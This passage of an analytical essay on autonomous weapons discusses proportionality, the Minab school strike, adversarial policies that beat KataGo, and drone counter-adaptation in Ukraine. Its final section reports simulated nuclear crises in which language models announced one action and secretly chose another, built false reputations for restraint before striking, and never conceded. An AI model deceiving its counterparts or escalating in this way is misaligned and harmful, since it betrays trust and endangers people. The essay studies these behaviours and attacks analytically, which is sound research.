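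The Air Force program and the Patriot both failed at classification, which can look like a bounded task. A human analyst would probably have done better with the overhead pictures, but only because people have seen so many objects from so many angles. More varied training could give a narrow system some of the same ability. Better training for the machine would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes, because their system's data was correct.

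### The rule of proportionality

Even perfect identification of a target doesn't settle whether to fire. Just Security, an online law journal, lists four principles of the law of war that apply to choosing targets. Attackers must have a military purpose (military necessity), distinguish military targets from civilians (distinction), avoid excessive harm to civilians (proportionality), and take reasonable precautions.

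The usual wording of the proportionality rule comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The rule forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the rule.

The rule compares two things that the attacker expects from one attack, though people often mistake it for a comparison of the two sides' casualties. An attack may therefore have been unlawful even if, by luck, it killed nobody, or lawful even if it went badly wrong.

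A program could calculate part of this. If there are n people near the target and person i has a probability p_i of dying, the expected number of deaths is

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Suppose a rocket launcher is beside a block of flats, and 20 residents each have a 10% chance of dying if a missile hits the launcher. The expected number of deaths is two. Armed forces already use software to make such estimates, but the estimates depend on knowing how many people are at home.

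The law has no formula for weighing those two deaths against the military advantage, which depends on facts that the drone's camera can't show. If the launcher is about to fire at a crowded railway station, destroying it may save dozens of lives. If it has no rockets left, or a ceasefire begins in an hour, destroying it achieves very little.

Critics of autonomous weapons use cases like this to argue that no narrow system can apply the rule:

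1. Applying the rule means weighing expected harm against military advantage.
2. The advantage depends on the wider situation, including plans, negotiations and what the enemy will do next.
3. A narrow system has only the information and aims that people gave it for its task.
4. So a narrow system can't apply the rule across the range of situations that war produces.

The third step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because people can make many of the necessary judgments before launch. A commander might enter a value for each launcher and a maximum number of expected deaths. But a launcher's value may change during the flight, so the argument is stronger the longer a weapon flies without new orders.

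A machine could also obey the law without weighing anything by following a stricter rule, such as never firing if there is any sign of a civilian within 200 metres. Following such a rule is much closer to a bounded task, and a program that did so reliably would rarely break the proportionality rule. But an enemy could then protect every launcher by parking it beside flats. The program would also need to detect people indoors, which a camera usually can't do.

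It is also unclear whether human commanders apply the rule well. Two reasonable officers could disagree about the launcher, and neither could prove the other wrong, which makes it hard to test whether a machine's judgement is as good as a person's. Some answers are still worse than others, and nearly everyone would agree that killing 20 residents to destroy an empty launcher is excessive.

### Can people settle the context in advance?

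Defenders of narrow weapons can accept that judgement is open-ended but argue that people can exercise it before launch, by limiting the place, time and kind of target. Wood and colleagues describe weapons that make the final choice of target within such limits, and a captain who switches on a ship's gun exercises judgement in advance in much the same way.

The reply works well in some places. If a column of enemy tanks is crossing an empty desert valley, a commander might launch a missile that can search a box 3 kilometres wide for ten minutes and attack only tanks. Because only soldiers are in the box, the commander can decide once that hitting any tank there would be lawful and worthwhile, and the missile can then choose a tank without any information about the war.

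A crowded town is a much harder test, beginning with identification. Suppose a program looks for military trucks, recognises 90% of them, and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for them. The share of its reports that are correct is

0.9M / (0.9M + 0.02C)

where M is the number of military trucks in the area and C the number of civilian vehicles. In a desert with ten military trucks and five civilian vehicles, the program reports nine military trucks and, on average, 0.1 civilian ones, so about 99% of its reports are correct. In a town with ten military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it reports nine military trucks and 20 civilian ones, so only 31% are correct. The program is equally good at telling vehicles apart in both places, but in the town most of its targets would be civilian.

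The commander could allow it to attack only tanks, which are hard to mistake for anything else on a street. This largely solves the identification problem, but a tank may be parked outside a bakery with 30 people queuing for bread. The commander could then choose a time when the streets are nearly empty, such as five in the morning during a curfew. But people would still be asleep indoors, and how many would depend on which building the tank is next to.

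Next the commander could limit the weapon to a single street whose buildings are known to be empty. If residents might return, permission to attack would have to expire within minutes rather than hours. Each restriction makes the weapon safer and leaves it fewer decisions. With enough restrictions, the commander is approving an immediate attack on one tank in one place, much as a Ukrainian pilot does before the guidance software takes over.

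So limits set in advance can make a narrow weapon usable in a town if people still do most of the identification and judgement, but such limits can't make searching the whole town a bounded task. Krulak's corporal faced the same difficulty when a crowd arrived and the rules of engagement stopped making sense.

Limits set in advance also fail if they rest on outdated facts. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Iran war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. The building had once belonged to a naval base next door. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that a wall separated it from the base and that it had become a school by 2016.

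Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), cites press reports that US investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated targeting data. It argues that this was a failure to take all feasible precautions. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* notes that five months later the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility or released its findings.

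It is not clear whether AI helped choose the school. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, US officials confirmed that AI helped analysts find potential targets in the operation, but an internal report denied that the technology caused this mistake. Maven includes Claude, a general-purpose language model that ranks targets and drafts legal justifications, according to Air Force Times. A model's broad abilities offer little protection if the database lists a school as a military building and nobody checks.

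The strike was about as bounded as an attack can be, with one building at fixed coordinates, and people had time to work out the context but got it wrong. Recent satellite images showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields, according to the Asser Institute, so a person checking them again, or perhaps a fairly simple program, might have caught the error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public maps and flag conflicts for people to review.

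Warnings about targeting intelligence help only if people act on them. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform already had alerts that its intelligence needed checking, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

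## Surprise, deception and adaptation

The strike on the Minab school apparently relied on a description of the site that was years out of date. A trained program can go out of date too, because its training covers only the conditions and enemy habits that its makers knew about. The argument that tactics needs general intelligence relies on this weakness, since its second step is that narrow systems do badly in situations nobody specified in advance. Good evidence supports that step, but its importance in a war depends on how often such situations arise and how quickly somebody can repair the system.

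### Why skill can stop where the training stops

The air resistance on a simple shape rises with the square of its speed. Suppose an engineer who doesn't know this measures the resistance only between 190 and 210 metres a second, and gets figures from about 90 to 110. The formula

resistance = speed − 100

fits these measurements to within 0.3%. At 400 m/s, though, it gives 300 when the true figure is 400, and at 100 m/s it gives no resistance at all. The measurements could not warn the engineer, because the wrong formula and the right one (speed squared divided by 400) almost coincide wherever there are data.

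A neural network is a far more flexible formula, with millions of numbers that training adjusts to suit only the cases in the training data. The network usually does well on new cases that fall between those it was trained on. Outside that range, its output may be sensible or absurd, and its reported confidence may not indicate which, as with the Air Force targeting program that was 90% confident and right a quarter of the time.

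Reinforcement learning adds another problem because it rewards good average performance. If a program always loses from one odd position that comes up once in 1,000 practice games, fixing the fault would raise its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training does little to fix it. But an opponent who knows about the position will try to bring it about in every game. Average performance is a reasonable guide to safety for a helicopter in gusty weather, but worst-case performance matters more in combat because an enemy can seek out weaknesses.

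### An easy missile and a cardboard box

The AlphaDogfight Trials produced a small example of skill that did not carry over. The Economist's *Fighter aircraft will soon get AI pilots* (2020) reports that the organisers sent in a cruise missile to see what would happen. A cruise missile follows a set path, so it should be an easier target than a fighter that dodges. The agents had beaten one in an earlier round, but they struggled after training for more demanding threats. Chris DeMay, who ran the laboratory's part of the programme, said that a human pilot "would have had no problem".

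The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting. New training changes the same numbers that produced the old skill, so once a program stops practising against an easy opponent, later training can make it play worse against that opponent. Lockheed Martin's agent practised most against the opponents that were still beating it, which is efficient but leaves little time for easy ones. A human tennis player, by contrast, can still return a child's serve after a year of training with professionals.

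Engineers can reduce forgetting by continuing to train a program against old opponents, so the episode is weak evidence of a permanent limit. The Economist gave no scores, and DeMay's remark about human pilots was a judgement, not a test result. Still, the episode suggests that people should check whether a program that can beat an expert can also beat a novice, as they assume a human pilot can.

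The second example comes from the defence analyst Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad, and a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to train it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the system and touch it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

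Scharre blames distributional shift, which happens when a system has to interpret something unlike its training data. The training data showed people walking, and nobody in the test looked like that. Scharre, quoted in Futurism, says a human "would have easily seen through" the tricks. A human guard doesn't need training examples of these tricks, because anyone familiar with boxes and trees knows that they don't cross a field by themselves. That knowledge comes from life outside guard duty, which is a good argument for broad knowledge.

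The test is weaker evidence about present systems. Six days of film of one squad is very little data, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do even in 2023. More varied training would probably have enabled the system to detect somersaulting Marines. But the Marines came up with their tricks in a day without being told which would work, and an enemy with a week to experiment would find others.

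### Beating a superhuman Go program

Neither the dogfighting agents nor the detector was nearly as skilled as the best Go programs, so enough skill might remove the weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. KataGo, a Go program, learned by playing against itself. It also searches ahead before each move, and it plays better when it examines more positions, called visits. At 4,096 visits a move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

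The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to do nothing but beat KataGo:

1. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from the games.
2. It could check which moves KataGo's network would favour in any position, but had no access to the numbers inside the network.
3. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
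4. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary made KataGo, playing without search, pass too early. Once both players had passed, the game ended with KataGo behind on points under the rules in use. The adversary won 99.9% of the time and took 0.13% as much computing to train as KataGo. The researchers then wrote a rule by hand that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the trick failed in all 1,000 test games.

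A newly trained adversary found a better strategy. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the protected KataGo at 4,096 visits. Against the unprotected version at 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour a move on a good home computer, it won 72% of 50 games.

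This adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then used the ring trick without a computer's help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

Go is about as bounded as a task can be. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and neither can introduce a new kind of stone. A situation nobody had prepared for still arose, because KataGo had practised against itself and apparently seldom met large rings of stones. Bounding a task rules out surprises in the rules and equipment, but an opponent can still find an unfamiliar position within the rules. This weakens the reply that surprise is rare in bounded tactical tasks.

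### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon lost all 50 test games against a newer network playing with modest search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games using a slightly different ring against the same network at 4,096 visits.

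Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was Wu's method, which by then included many more ring positions. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training the program to resist each new adversary. The third used a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from how KataGo's network processes the board.

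| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Same adversary, trained further | 4,096 | 4% |
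| New type of network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the two-stone gift, a trick that doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives up two stones, apparently to capture one in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, but the protection did not carry over to slightly different rings, whereas people can handle all the variants about equally well. The 4% in the table is still encouraging for defenders, because the nine rounds, combined with a lot of search, blocked one fresh adversary almost completely. Over those rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Training against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore close the gap, as Tseng and colleagues suggest, but nobody has shown this.

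*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the weakness among the known flaws of programs that teach themselves. KataGo's list of updates up to April 2026 includes stronger networks but no fix for the weakness, though it also omits the training on ring positions.

### What varied training adds

Self-play removes many weaknesses before anyone can use them. Wang and colleagues point out that it tends to find the easy exploits first, and the program then learns to avoid them. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but the researchers knew of nobody who had found the ring trick earlier. A narrow system can therefore be hard to surprise by ordinary means.

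An agent that plays only against a copy of itself develops habits that the copy shares. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes an agent in a simple coin-collecting game that relied on other agents always passing it clockwise. A program that looks for such habits exposed this one, and agents that trained against programs of that kind scored well under attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) discusses methods that vary the opponent and the surroundings together. The racing drone kept flying outside the range of its simulation tests, which suggests that variety also helps real machines.

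People also handle novelty poorly. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria used the SA-6, a mobile Soviet missile whose guidance signal the Israeli pilots' warning equipment could not detect. Israel had some of the most experienced combat pilots in the world, but it lost dozens of aircraft within days. The pilots' general intelligence did not prevent these losses, though a program would probably have done no better.

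Tseng and colleagues require that a system not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, which is a fairer standard than success in every situation. KataGo fails this test when it meets a ring, and so did the Marine detector. A program shot down by the SA-6 in 1973 would have passed, because the missile shot down human pilots too. Language models are broader but also fail badly on inputs designed to defeat them, which is a reason to doubt that general ability alone would solve the problem.

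### One fight and a whole campaign

Competence over a campaign differs from competence at one moment because a force has to keep doing well while the enemy looks for a counter. The Israeli pilots did badly in their first encounters with the SA-6, but their air force changed its tactics and equipment during the war.

A Go match in July 2026 showed this kind of learning on a small scale. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, faced KataGo in three games with a two-stone head start, after months of study. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, Shin lost the first game after struggling with an unfamiliar move. Two days later, he chose a different reply in the opening and played a long, well-studied sequence that settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves. This left KataGo fewer ways to vary the game, and Shin won.

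*Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin also won the third game. Shin had two days to think, whereas KataGo does not learn between the games of a match. Shin's starting advantage mattered a great deal, as the broadcast's estimates gave Shin a 99% chance of winning before the first move. Even after the win, Shin was not confident of doing it consistently.

A toy model shows how much the speed of learning can matter. Suppose a new system works until the enemy finds a counter, which takes d days. It then fails completely until engineers have retrained it, which takes r days, and after that the enemy has to start again. Each cycle lasts d + r days and the system works for d of them, so it is effective for this share of the time:

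d / (d + r)

| Days the enemy needs (d) | Days to retrain (r) | Share of time effective |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% |

A system that the enemy can counter in five days but its owner can retrain overnight is effective for a larger share of the time than one that resists for a month but takes ten days to repair. That share depends only on the ratio between the time the enemy needs to counter the system and the time its owner needs to repair it, so it stays the same if both sides become ten times faster. To be effective 90% of the time, a force has to repair its system nine times as fast as the enemy can break it.

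The model makes several assumptions, and most of them are too kind to the system:

- Engineers notice the counter on the day it appears. If that takes four days, r rises from one to five in the last row, and the share falls from 83% to 50%.
- Retraining always works. The ring attack came back in new shapes, so a repair may last less time than the original system did.
- The enemy starts looking for the next counter only when the repaired system appears, and never gets faster with practice.
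- A countered system is useless. This is too harsh, because many keep some value. If a countered system keeps a fraction c of its value, the share becomes (d + cr)/(d + r).
- Every day matters equally.

### The pace in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, both sides race to find counters and repairs. The drone expert Samuel Bendett, quoted by the Washington think tank CEPA, estimates that the cycle of new drones and new defences takes between two weeks and three months.

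The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes researchers under Ukraine's defence ministry who take apart Russian drones that soldiers recover. They estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can make further changes after two or three. In the model, with d at two to three months and r at four to six, Ukraine's countermeasures would work between 25% and 43% of the time.

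The model simplifies how both sides behave. Russian engineers can start on the next change before Ukraine's countermeasure is ready, which would make the true share lower. Russia also keeps using older drones, against which older countermeasures still work.

Russia's switch to jet-powered drones in 2026 showed how long a defender can take to adapt. Ukraine had often used cheap FPV interceptor drones against the slower propeller-driven type, and the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) puts its peak interception rate at around 95%. Russia then launched about 450 fast drones in June and 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data in Outlook India's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine’s Air-Defence Gap*. When Ukraine tested new interceptors in early July, several became hard to control at speeds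 that sometimes passed 400 kilometres an hour, and others crashed.

By November, the defence had partly caught up. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 56 of 74 jet drones, or 76%, on 3 November. In the last full week of the month it stopped 77.4% of 1,126 jet drones, compared with 91% of slower types, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. These are the Ukrainian military's own counts. They suggest that the defence had largely adapted, but not fully, about five months after the jets appeared in large numbers, which fits the researchers' estimate of four to six months.

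*How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026) blames military and political leaders for failing to anticipate jet drones, so people with general intelligence were surprised too. Adapting required faster interceptors, factories to build them and crews to operate them. Narrow software was not the main problem, because a software update could not have given slow drones the speed they needed.

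Some counters require only new software, and Shield AI wants to update aircraft overnight between sorties, though this is a goal and not a record of what it has done in combat. Against an enemy at the quick end of Bendett's range, with d at 14 days, a one-day repair would keep a system effective 93% of the time. Repairs can also take far longer, since each policy that flew Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent took up to a month to train. With r at 30 days, the share drops to 32%. Small corrections are much quicker, and Lockheed Martin's engineers made some to their missile-dodging agents within hours.

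An overnight update also leaves little time for testing. Run-time assurance could still keep the jet from hitting the ground, because the assurance code doesn't have to change with each update, but it couldn't show that the new version fights better than the old one.

### Who supplies the adaptation

In most of these cases, only the people adapted. Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training, partly because online players kept finding new ones, and Ukrainian researchers take wrecked drones apart. The adversaries that beat KataGo are an exception, because a training program found the ring trick without guidance from anyone who understood Go. So finding a counter doesn't always take general intelligence, at least when the attacker can practise against a copy of the target.

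General-purpose models can now do some of the work that engineers did, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), a language model writes programs for a pursuer and an evader in a simple chase, then uses the results to write new versions meant to beat the current opponent. A similar arrangement could rewrite a fighter's tactics between flights.

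A repair has several stages, and AI would speed up some more than others. Somebody has to notice that the system is failing, work out what the enemy did, add it to the simulator, retrain the program, test it and install it. Coding and retraining are the easiest stages to automate. Noticing the failure and working out its cause depend on evidence, which may be behind enemy lines. The Ukrainian researchers had found a new magnetic sensor in a Russian drone a week or two before they spoke to The Kyiv Independent, and were still investigating what it was for.

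Suppose noticing and understanding a counter takes five days and everything after that takes ten. Against an enemy who needs 15 days to develop a new counter, the system works half the time. If AI does the later steps in one night, the response time r falls from 15 days to six, and the system works 71% of the time. This is a large gain, but noticing and understanding the counter now takes five of the six days.

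The enemy can use the same tools to shorten d. Training the ring adversary took one graphics processor about 2,200 days, so 1,000 processors could in principle do it in a little over two. The enemy needs a copy of the system to practise against, but may get one from a drone that comes down intact. The enemy could also mislead a force that retrains its software every night on the day's fights, by having its pilots fly one way for a week and differently on the eighth day.

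If a general-purpose model repairs the aircraft's software, the organisational reading of "requires" still holds, though some of the general intelligence may be in a machine on the ground. The aircraft's own software can stay narrow, which counts against the machine reading. But an enemy who saves a new trick for the main attack can use it on every aircraft the same night, before anyone can repair the software.

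## Whether combat judgement needs another kind of reasoning

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, specialists in international politics at the University of Leicester, argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) that machine learning uses the wrong kind of logic for military command, so no amount of training will make it good at the job. If they are right, more training between flights may help a narrow system counter a new trick, but it will never give the system judgement.

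### Three kinds of inference

One night in the American War of Independence shows the three kinds of inference that logicians usually distinguish. On 2 January 1777, the British general Charles Cornwallis had George Washington's army pinned at Trenton between a creek and an icy river, and decided to attack in the morning. The British could see campfires and hear men digging across the creek.

- Deduction applies a rule to a case, and its conclusion must be true if the rule and the facts are. An army can't cross a deep river without boats, so if Washington has no boats, he can't leave by the river.
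- Induction generalises from many cases. On most nights, an army that keeps its fires going and digs trenches is still there at dawn, so this one probably will be too.
- Abduction works back from the evidence to whatever would best explain it. Fires and digging may mean that the army is settling in, or that a few hundred men are keeping up appearances while the rest leave.

Washington had a few hundred men feed the fires and make digging noises while the rest of his army wrapped the gun wheels in cloth and marched round the British in the dark. In the morning they attacked Princeton, behind Cornwallis.

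Abduction involves thinking of possible explanations and choosing among them. Choosing can be a calculation. Suppose Cornwallis gives Washington a 10% chance of slipping away, and thinks he would see campfires 95% of the time if Washington's army stayed. If he has never thought of a decoy, he might expect fires only 5% of the time if the army was leaving. Seeing fires then cuts the chance that it is leaving to about 0.6%. If he realises that a clever general would leave the fires burning, he should expect them just as often whether the army stays or leaves, so the chance remains 10%. The difficult part is thinking of the decoy, since the arithmetic is easy.

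### Hunter and Bowen's argument

The argument has five steps.

1. War by its nature demands decisions based on abduction.
2. Machine learning relies on induction.
3. Neither kind of inference can stand in for the other.
4. So more data and more computing power cannot give machine learning what command requires.
5. So AI is of limited use in command, "both tactical and strategic".

This claim is stronger than the complaint that narrow systems do badly in situations nobody specified, because Hunter and Bowen also say that more varied training would not help. They credit their starting point to Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI*. Johnson, writing about AI in military command, likewise argues that decisions in uncertain conditions take far more than cheap data and "inductive machine logic".

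Some decisions in war require abduction, including the one Cornwallis faced, but others don't. A ship's gun that fires at anything fast and incoming can work without any explanation of what its sensors detect. A commander can also sometimes choose a plan that works whichever explanation is true. For example, patrols on every road out of Trenton would have met Washington's column whether or not anyone had suspected a decoy.

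The claim that machine learning relies on induction describes how a program acquires its skill, but not everything it does afterwards. When the Go program KataGo searches ahead, it follows the rules to their consequences, which is closer to deduction. Narrow AI also doesn't have to use machine learning, though Hunter and Bowen treat the two as the same. TacAir-Soar was narrow, but people wrote its rules and it didn't learn from examples. Some of those rules let it make simple guesses about what a radar contact was.

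Adding examples does not turn an inductive argument into an abductive one, but it does not follow that a system trained on examples can never come up with good explanations. People learn largely from examples too, and a doctor who has seen thousands of patients can explain a combination of symptoms that none of them had. The doctor may also be relying on something besides examples, but only tests can show whether a trained program can have it as well.

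*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) gives an example of the kind of reasoning to test. A commander tells a language model that a hostage is probably on one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The model searches the sensor data, notices that three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer with reasons. That would be abductive reasoning from thin evidence, but the example describes what such a system could do and doesn't report a trial.

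In their notes, Hunter and Bowen describe undecidability as the biggest of the hurdles they identify. A question is undecidable if no program could answer every instance of it correctly, however long it ran. They cite a 2019 proof that players of the card game Magic: The Gathering can arrange the cards so that the game behaves like a computer, and that no program can work out the winner in every such arrangement. If a card game with printed rules has this property, war may well have it too. But the proof doesn't show that people have an advantage over machines, since nobody has shown that a human player could work out the winner in every such arrangement either. It also concerns deliberately constructed positions, and in practice people play and win games of Magic.

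### Whether the argument reaches the cockpit

Hunter and Bowen do mean to include tactics. In one note, they discuss two writers who denied that mastering Go amounts to strategy but seemed to accept that AI has some tactical skill, and they call the writers' case "not pessimistic enough". In another, they cite the trouble that the AlphaDogfight agents had with an easier threat.

Their reasons concern command, which means working out what is going on and deciding what to do about it, but much tactical work isn't command in this sense. The Stanford helicopter program landed 25 times with the engine off without explaining anything. NASA's dogfighting program of the 1970s extended a curve to do what a pilot may experience as guessing the opponent's intention.

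The argument does apply to Krulak's corporal, who had to work out what the gunmen at the barricade wanted, and to a pilot deciding whether a quiet field is safe to land in, since both make tactical decisions from little evidence. It also applies to a fight beyond visual range when the enemy has something nobody had listed in advance, like the missile batteries that shot down simulated pilots in 1994. If Hunter and Bowen are right, narrow systems can't handle these open-ended parts of tactics, but their argument doesn't show that narrow systems can't fly, aim or win a duel.

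### Cheap prediction and costly judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, use economics rather than logic to reach a similar conclusion about people. They argue that machine learning lowers the cost of statistical prediction, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that prediction needs. Calculators, for example, made it more useful to know which sums were worth doing. Their earlier Brookings essay, *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020), states the general rule that when a technology replaces one skill, the skills that complement it become more important.

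An article from Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, lists their four parts of a decision: data about the situation, prediction, judgement about which action best fits one's goals and values, and the action itself. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, in The National Interest, uses the example of an umbrella. A program can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying one.

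A little arithmetic shows why better prediction makes judgement matter more. Suppose a commander must decide whether to fire at an unknown aircraft. Firing is worth it if

p × V > (1 − p) × H

where p is the probability that the aircraft is hostile, V is the value of shooting down a hostile one and H is the harm of shooting down a civilian one. A commander who thinks H is four times V should fire when p is above 80%. One who thinks H is 99 times V should wait for 99%. With an old sensor that never gives a figure above 60%, both commanders hold fire every time, and their disagreement makes no difference. With a new sensor that often gives 90%, one fires and the other doesn't. The sensor can't settle which of them is right.

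Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that war often lacks the conditions under which prediction works, not that machines are unable to reason. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* lists several of these conditions. AI needs plentiful data and many chances to train, but war is full of fog and friction, and wars are rare. Companies that use AI also work under the rule of law, which is scarce in war. A simulated dogfight, however, supplies both the data and the practice.

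On their view, then, a narrow system could be very good at a bounded tactical task. Their view also supports the organisational reading of "requires", since somebody must set the values even when a machine makes every prediction. One objection is that a program could learn the commander's values too. From a few hundred decisions, it might estimate that the commander treats H as four times V. That estimate should work for familiar kinds of target, but it would be a poor guide if the next aircraft were carrying a peace delegation.

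Later writers on strategy mostly agree about judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts, but thinks no one can rely on it for judgement. Brenner also thinks it won't end strategic surprise, partly because enemies will corrupt the data. In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI in command systems speeds up old procedures and also spreads the thinking across people and machines in a new way. That makes it harder to identify judgement as a separate step and assign it to a person.

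### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In their notes, Hunter and Bowen place general AI in science fiction and cite Larson's view that no known research could lead to it. That position was more reasonable in 2023 than it is now that general-purpose models can do so much, even if they still fall short of a person's range. Because these models come from machine learning, they also test the argument. If inductive training rules out abduction, they should be unable to infer what an opponent intends.

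Kenneth Payne, who advised in 2021 that people should keep strategy for themselves, has looked at what they do. *AI Arms and Influence* describes 21 simulated nuclear crises, 329 turns in all, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself. A turn went like this:

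1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and what the opponent was likely to want.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move and gave its confidence in the forecast.
3. It announced an action publicly, then chose one privately. The two didn't have to match.

Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of the options in words, without numbers or a ranking. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the choice was told it was an accident.

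All three models used deception, in different ways. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but usually went further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear. In one game, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. Gemini's actions matched its announcements about half the time, and it described its unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait".

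The results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. The table gives wins and losses, excluding games each model played against itself.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when losing badly. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model used any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. When models de-escalated, they used less violence but conceded nothing.

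The models tried to explain their opponents' behaviour, and some of their explanations were right. Claude concluded that GPT-5.2 was a habitual bluffer because it had twice threatened nuclear action and then done less. In the games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's moves were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000. Other explanations were wrong in ways typical of people. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept going further than it had announced and attributed this to poor self-control, but in Payne's reading Claude was doing it on purpose. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms might hide a real strike, but still forecast restraint and lost to that strike. Cornwallis had made much the same mistake about Washington's campfires at Trenton.

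This counts against the claim that a system trained on examples can't do abduction. The models may only have been repeating ideas from the many books on nuclear strategy in their training data, but they still produced a usable theory of an opponent they had never met, which Hunter and Bowen's argument was supposed to rule out. A fairer objection is that the procedure required the models to think about the opponent on every turn, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have done so without being asked.

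A simulation like this can show what kinds of reasoning a model produces, whether its forecasts come true and whether its behaviour changes with the circumstances. It can't show what the model would do if real cities were at stake, or whether it treated the crisis as a game to be won. Every game produced a winner, which may have discouraged concessions. Only four of GPT-5.2's games against another model had no deadline. The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the rest of the scenario. The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, though its own choices were already extreme.

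Payne's tournament also had no human players, so we can't tell from it whether people would have conceded more. History suggests that they sometimes do. The Cuban missile crisis ended when the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba and the United States quietly agreed to take its own out of Turkey. Payne cites a 2024 study that compared how language models and national security experts handled the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were easily swayed by how the researchers framed the scenario, and couldn't properly represent different kinds of opponent. The models of 2026 seem much better at representing opponents, but their failure to concede even once in 21 games gives little reason to think they are less aggressive.

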